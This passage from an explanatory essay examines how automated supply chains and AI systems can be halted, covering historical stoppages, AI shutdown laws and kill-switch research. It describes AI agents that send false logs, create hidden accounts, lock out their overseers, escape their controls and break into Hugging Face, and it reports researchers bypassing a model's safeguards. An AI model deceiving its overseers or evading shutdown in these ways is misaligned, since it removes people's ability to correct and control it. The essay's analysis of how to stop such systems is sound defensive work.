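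The British government supported JLR itself by guaranteeing a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion. The loan did not meet the government export credit agency's normal criteria, so the business secretary had to instruct the agency to guarantee it (Mahajan, 2025, *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*). Smaller companies could not count on such help. If the wholesaler in the chilled-food chain had to switch everything off for five weeks, the vegetable packer might go bankrupt before the first new order arrived. A payment system that can run on its own would be a cheap precaution against this.

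### Pigs that could not wait

JLR could leave half-built cars where they stood, but American pig farmers couldn't do the same with their pigs when Covid-19 spread among slaughterhouse workers in the spring of 2020. Smithfield closed its plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, which handled about 5% of the nation's pork, after the governor and the mayor asked it to. Other companies closed plants too, and by the end of April the industry was slaughtering about 40% fewer pigs than normal.

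The pigs kept gaining about two pounds (0.9 kg) a day. Slaughterhouse equipment is built for pigs within a certain size range, so a pig that waits too long may grow too big to process. It also takes up barn space that a younger pig will soon need. Farmers slowed the pigs' growth with less nourishing feed and warmer barns. Some still ran out of room and had to kill healthy pigs and dispose of the bodies, and there is no complete count of how many they killed.

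Farmers could not quickly reduce the number of pigs on the way either. A sow is pregnant for nearly four months and her piglets take about six more to reach market weight, so a farmer who stopped breeding on the day the slaughterhouse closed would still have had pigs ready for slaughter ten months later. In the beer game, by contrast, the last delivery arrived within five weeks of the last sale.

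The backlog would also have taken far longer to clear than to build up. The United States normally slaughters around half a million pigs on a working day, so a 40% cut leaves 200,000 more on farms each day, or two million after ten working days. If the plants then ran 5% above their normal rate, they would need 80 working days, or sixteen weeks, to catch up.

This pressure helped determine when the plants reopened. On 28 April President Trump signed an order intended to keep meat plants open, although some local officials still wanted them closed. A Tyson plant in Waterloo, Iowa, closed on 22 April and was working again by 7 May, with screens between workers and testing for the virus. If farmers and shops had been able to wait, the companies could have taken longer to put those protections in place.

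Automated plants would not have had to close because workers caught Covid-19, but the pigs would still have kept growing during any other stoppage. The dairy in the chilled-food chain has the same problem. If the wholesaler's ordering agent stops buying milk, farmers still have to milk the cows, and someone has to collect the milk, find another buyer or pour it away. American farmers poured away a great deal of milk that April, after schools and restaurants closed.

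### How the cases score

The table shows how well each stop met the four requirements for a deliberate halt. Nobody chose the stoppages at Toyota and Aisin, so they are scored on how well the same stop would have worked for an operator who wanted to end production of one car model or one valve.

| Case | Selective | Safe | Complete | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, 2022 and 2023 | No: every model stopped | Yes | Yes, within Japan | Untested: Toyota restarted as soon as it could |
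| Aisin, 1997 | No: car plants closed too | No: it began with a fire | Only for about three days | No: 62 other firms took over |
| Colonial, 2021 | No: the whole pipeline stopped after an attack on office systems | The pipeline was safe, but drivers hoarded petrol | Nearly: staff ran small sections by hand | Yes, until the company restarted it |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Partly: smelters kept running, but some presses stopped | Yes | Partly: many plants carried on by hand | Yes, until staff had restored the computers |
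| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | No: payments and spare parts stopped too | The factories were safe, but suppliers needed cash | Yes, for car production | Yes, for five weeks |
| Meat plants, 2020 | Partly: companies closed individual plants, but farms filled up | Safer for workers, not for pigs | No: pigs kept growing | Briefly: many reopened within weeks |

The scores for selectivity are poor, but these stoppages were recorded because something went wrong, as were the accidents at refineries and pipelines. Toyota's Japanese plants also close on purpose for about a week at New Year, in early May and in August, and suppliers know the dates long in advance. They run down their stocks, schedule repairs and send their workers on holiday. The chain then halts smoothly and restarts on time, even though it is so tightly coupled that a problem with one supplier's server could stop it in two days. Much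 of the damage in the table probably came from the lack of notice, and the wholesaler could not give notice either once a laboratory had found peanut in a meal.

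## Laws, emergency plans and readiness to switch off AI

If the wholesaler had no time to give notice, it would depend on what the companies had already prepared. A law can require them to prepare, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write shutdown duties for AI. Nearly every one of these duties applies to a single system and its owner.

### Three legal texts

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit stop requirement. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system must design it so that the people who oversee it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. This allows a controlled wind-down for systems that need one, as the machinery standards do. Companies that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must suspend it if they have reason to think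 it endangers people's health, safety or basic rights.

The high-risk list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, but not in the supply of food. The Act would therefore cover software that keeps a power grid from failing, but probably not the wholesaler's ordering agent. The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

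An early version of Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The version that became law requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The Act's main purpose is to protect people's right to own and use computers, so the state may restrict lawful computing only where it can show that a narrow restriction is necessary. A Montana official who wanted to switch off a whole computing site might first have to show that a smaller stop would not have worked.

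California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. They would have had to stop training the model and stop running every copy or modified version under their control, after considering whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill selected models by their size and cost, so it would not have covered a small model that runs a chemical plant. Newsom objected to these criteria because they ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

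| Text | Status | What someone must be able to stop | Effects on other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but the duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | One high-risk AI system | No duty beyond reaching a safe state |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Law since 2025 | Nothing specific | Depends on the owner's policy |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Large models that the developer controls | The developer must consider disruption to critical infrastructure |

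Only SB 1047 would have required anyone to consider how a shutdown would affect the rest of the supply chain, and it gave that task to the model's developer, which could hardly do it. A developer whose model reaches a food wholesaler through a cloud company has no way of knowing that a hospital with one day's food depends on that wholesaler.

European food law shows that legal duties can cover a whole supply chain. Every food business in the EU must know which business supplied each product and which businesses bought it, and one that finds it has sold unsafe food must withdraw it and tell the authorities. Each company records only its direct suppliers and customers, so nobody needs a map of the whole chain. Under a similar rule for automated systems, the wholesaler would have had to list the services its ordering agent needed and the systems that acted on the agent's output. The manager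 could then have seen that shutting down the agent would close the order file the warehouse robots relied on.

### Switches at every layer

American politicians have mostly asked for an "AI kill switch". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, sponsors a bill with that name. According to DW, the German broadcaster, the bill would have the AI company disable or slow down several technical processes rather than create a physical switch. Two years after his veto, Newsom issued an executive order to advance the creation of a kill switch in California.

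*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes switches that could exist at many levels, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation that can technically carry out a stop, which may not be the company that made or owns the AI. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network company could block one address or cut many connections, and a data centre could disconnect one chip or the whole building.

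The guide recommends matching the stop to the incident. Someone who misuses a commercial model may need only to lose their access, whereas an agent that has escaped unnoticed may call for several broad stops at once. Before giving an order, officials would have to answer these questions:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that would end it?
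- Who controls that action, and how can anyone reach them?
- How will anyone check that it worked?

In the peanut case, the laboratory's report answers the first question. A good answer to the second is to block one product at the warehouse, but a manager who sees the problem as a faulty agent may never consider it. The third depends on whether the contractor has someone on duty at six in the evening. The fourth is the hardest, because orders and lorries may still be on their way when every system reports being idle. A company could work out most of these answers for its main products in an afternoon, before an emergency, and keep them on paper.

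### Six steps, and why each might fail

Colgan and colleagues, who called cutting the power a weak backstop in their Brown University paper, arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six steps. Each step is broader and costlier than the last, so officials would normally try them in order.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the AI | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
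| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach them, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to cut it off | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
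| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The paper illustrates the steps with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses an AI model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent, so step 3 fails. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the firm false logs. It also creates accounts for itself that nobody has listed, so step 2 fails as well.

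The problem with the logs matters most because the other steps depend on step 1. Suppose each step works 80% of the time. If any one of the six could end the incident alone, they would all fail only about once in 16,000 incidents. But if nobody detects the problem, nobody tries steps 2 to 6, so the overall chance of failure is slightly above 20%. Adding a seventh step would barely change that figure. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system might also try to make several steps fail together, for example by deceiving or threatening the people who would order the shutdown.

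The legal obstacle to step 6 is mainly delay. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) summarises the paper's finding that American power law does not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing site that endangers people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. Finding the right building may also be slow. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous.

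In a true civilisational emergency, officials might ignore these obstacles. The paper therefore focuses on a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. It leaves out ordinary failures because somebody can order the owners to act. A supply chain whose machines all obey is one of these easier cases, and steps 1 to 4 would usually be enough to stop the software. The ladder has no step for dealing with meals already in the warehouse.

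Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Who should decide is also unsettled. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, consider it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. By then, the US government's treatment of a commercial product had already raised all three questions in practice.

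### Two models withdrawn in an evening

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most powerful model for general use. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations. Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got information about carrying out a cyberattack. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the dates of what followed.

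| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 worldwide |
| 12 June | The US government orders it to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 to return to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls after Anthropic adds safeguards |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms, and soon afterwards on those of the large cloud companies |

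The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own employees. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign, so it could comply only by cutting off all users, including Americans. Anthropic's other models kept running.

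Companies that had already adopted Fable noticed at once. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that sessions in progress began to fail and new requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Three large cloud services and a popular programming tool lost Fable at the same time. *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), a note from the business research firm Gartner, judged the immediate harm limited because the model had been available for only three days.

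Suppose the wholesaler's ordering agent had been running on Fable that evening, and the session had failed after it bought the milk but before it bought the vegetables. The software would restart on Opus 4.8, perhaps without the wholesaler noticing at first, and the older model would work through the list from the top. Unless each order carried a unique number, the dairy would deliver the milk twice.

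These events show that a model hosted by one company can be a chokepoint, since one decision removed it from every platform within hours. They are weak evidence of how much a withdrawal would disrupt a supply chain, because hardly anyone depended on Fable yet and a substitute took over automatically. The withdrawal of a model that thousands of firms had used for a year would give much better evidence.

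They are also limited evidence about halting a system inside the United States. The government used export controls, and Anthropic obeyed while objecting publicly, so the government did not need a court or a power company. But export controls restrict who may use a product. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, an American wholesaler could have kept its agent running throughout.

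The models came back gradually. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* reported that Mythos 5 went first to organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at more than 100. When Fable returned after nearly nineteen days, it blocked more questions about cybersecurity and passed some to Opus 4.8, and some users complained that it handled coding and basic biology worse than before. A company that restarts an agent after such a halt should test it again, even if the company's own software has not changed.

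### Thirty-five seconds

AI developers can stop their own work much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model is producing output on the company's research computers. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

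Earlier in 2026, AI agents escaped their controls and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that OpenAI overhauled its response system after this incident and aims to fully automate shutdown for severe problems.

Thirty-five seconds is fast for a person, but software trading at Knight Capital's 2012 rate would make about 52,000 trades in that time. An ordering agent could easily finish its night's purchases. A limit on the agent's hourly spending would contain the damage without anyone having to make a decision.

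The figure also measures time only from the decision to intervene. Enbridge's staff could stop their pumps at any time, but more than seventeen hours passed between the rupture and the closing of the valves. The figure covers research jobs that OpenAI controls from end to end, not the models its customers use. The nearest equivalent in the chilled-food chain would be the kitchen stopping its own ovens, which was not what made the chain hard to halt.

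### Substitutes that keep working

Companies can make a model less of a chokepoint by having another one ready. Gartner advises them not to rely on the replacement that a supplier chooses automatically. It recommends deciding in advance which tasks a substitute may take over and which should pause because the substitute may do them worse, use tools differently or behave less safely. It also recommends ranking automated processes by how important they are, how independently they run and how easy their mistakes are to reverse.

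A ready substitute is a drawback when operators want the halt. If Anthropic had withdrawn a model because it was ordering dangerous goods, automatic replacement would have sent the same instructions to Opus 4.8, which might have ordered the same goods. A substitute that keeps the hospital supplied can also continue the deliveries of peanut meals.

One answer is for the wholesaler to set up a simpler reserve as the substitute, which buys only fixed quantities of what its most vulnerable customers cannot do without, and nothing on a list of blocked products. This reserve would not need an AI model, and a simple formula like the one in the typhoon experiment would probably be enough.

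People could also take over, but they would need a short list as well. Suppose the agent orders 2,000 products every night and a clerk can check stock and place orders for 60 products an hour. One clerk would need about 33 hours to order everything, but only two and a half hours if 150 products are essential. This assumes the clerk has the suppliers' phone numbers, a recent stock count and permission to spend the money. The only way to find out is to turn the agent off one night and let someone try.

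In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI in computers that control industrial equipment. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant without it, skills that Norsk Hydro's retired workers still had. They recommend keeping people responsible for important decisions, covering AI failure in safety and emergency procedures, and making sure that AI can fail without disrupting essential work.

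The guidance is voluntary and meant for plant owners. The kitchen could follow it fully and keep its ovens safe by hand, while the wholesaler, whose ordering software isn't covered because it is not industrial equipment, had nobody who could place an order. A drill that included both companies would quickly reveal this. The Piper Alpha inquiry recommended much the same for neighbouring platforms.

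### When the switch is the danger

Any mechanism that can stop a food supply is attractive to people who want to do harm. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim in its headline. The headline overstates the risk of a switch that blocks one product, but the claim deserves an answer when a switch can stop a whole network.

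Suppose that in any year there is a 0.5% chance that a company needs to stop all its automated purchasing, and a 2% chance that an attacker or a mistake stops it needlessly. Needless halts would outnumber necessary ones by four to one, so the switch would be worth having only if a necessary halt prevented more than four times the harm that a needless one causes. If the switch worked only half the time when the company needed it, that threshold would rise to eight times. Preventing a possible catastrophe may easily meet even the higher threshold, but stopping a batch of mislabelled meals would not easily do so, which is a reason to make the halt narrower before making the switch more powerful.

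An off switch may fail because it depends on the system it is supposed to stop. The Examiner's article describes a scenario in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people in charge. Ordinary faults can also block a shutdown. During its 2025 outage, Amazon's cloud could not process some shutdown requests. The remedy is a separate way to stop the system, such as a person at the warehouse who can block a product without logging in to the wholesaler's system.

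Engineers also have to choose what happens when the switch breaks. OpenAI's choice to stop everything suits research, where a needless stop mainly wastes time. If the wholesaler made the same choice, a fault in its emergency system would cut off the hospital. It would be safer for the wholesaler's main agent to stop and the reserve with the short list to take over.

Governments can misuse a switch as well. Anthropic complained that the June order gave no details of the security concern, and that the weaknesses it had seen demonstrated were minor ones that other public models could also find. The government may have had better reasons than it gave. Bove noted that the possibility of further interventions created uncertainty around the company's plans to go public. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that the episode gives other countries a strong incentive to build their own models. If they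 do, a later order to one American company would stop much less, so a government that uses such orders carelessly may not be able to rely on them in an emergency.

Different rules for different stops would reduce the risk. In the chilled-food chain, one company could still block a single product on its own, while stopping all purchasing could require agreement from two of three named people, the same rule used for the plant sensors. The order to stop all purchasing could also lapse after two days unless the same people renewed it, which would limit the damage from a mistake or a stolen password. The block on the peanut meal should have no time limit, because the meals would still contain peanut after two days.
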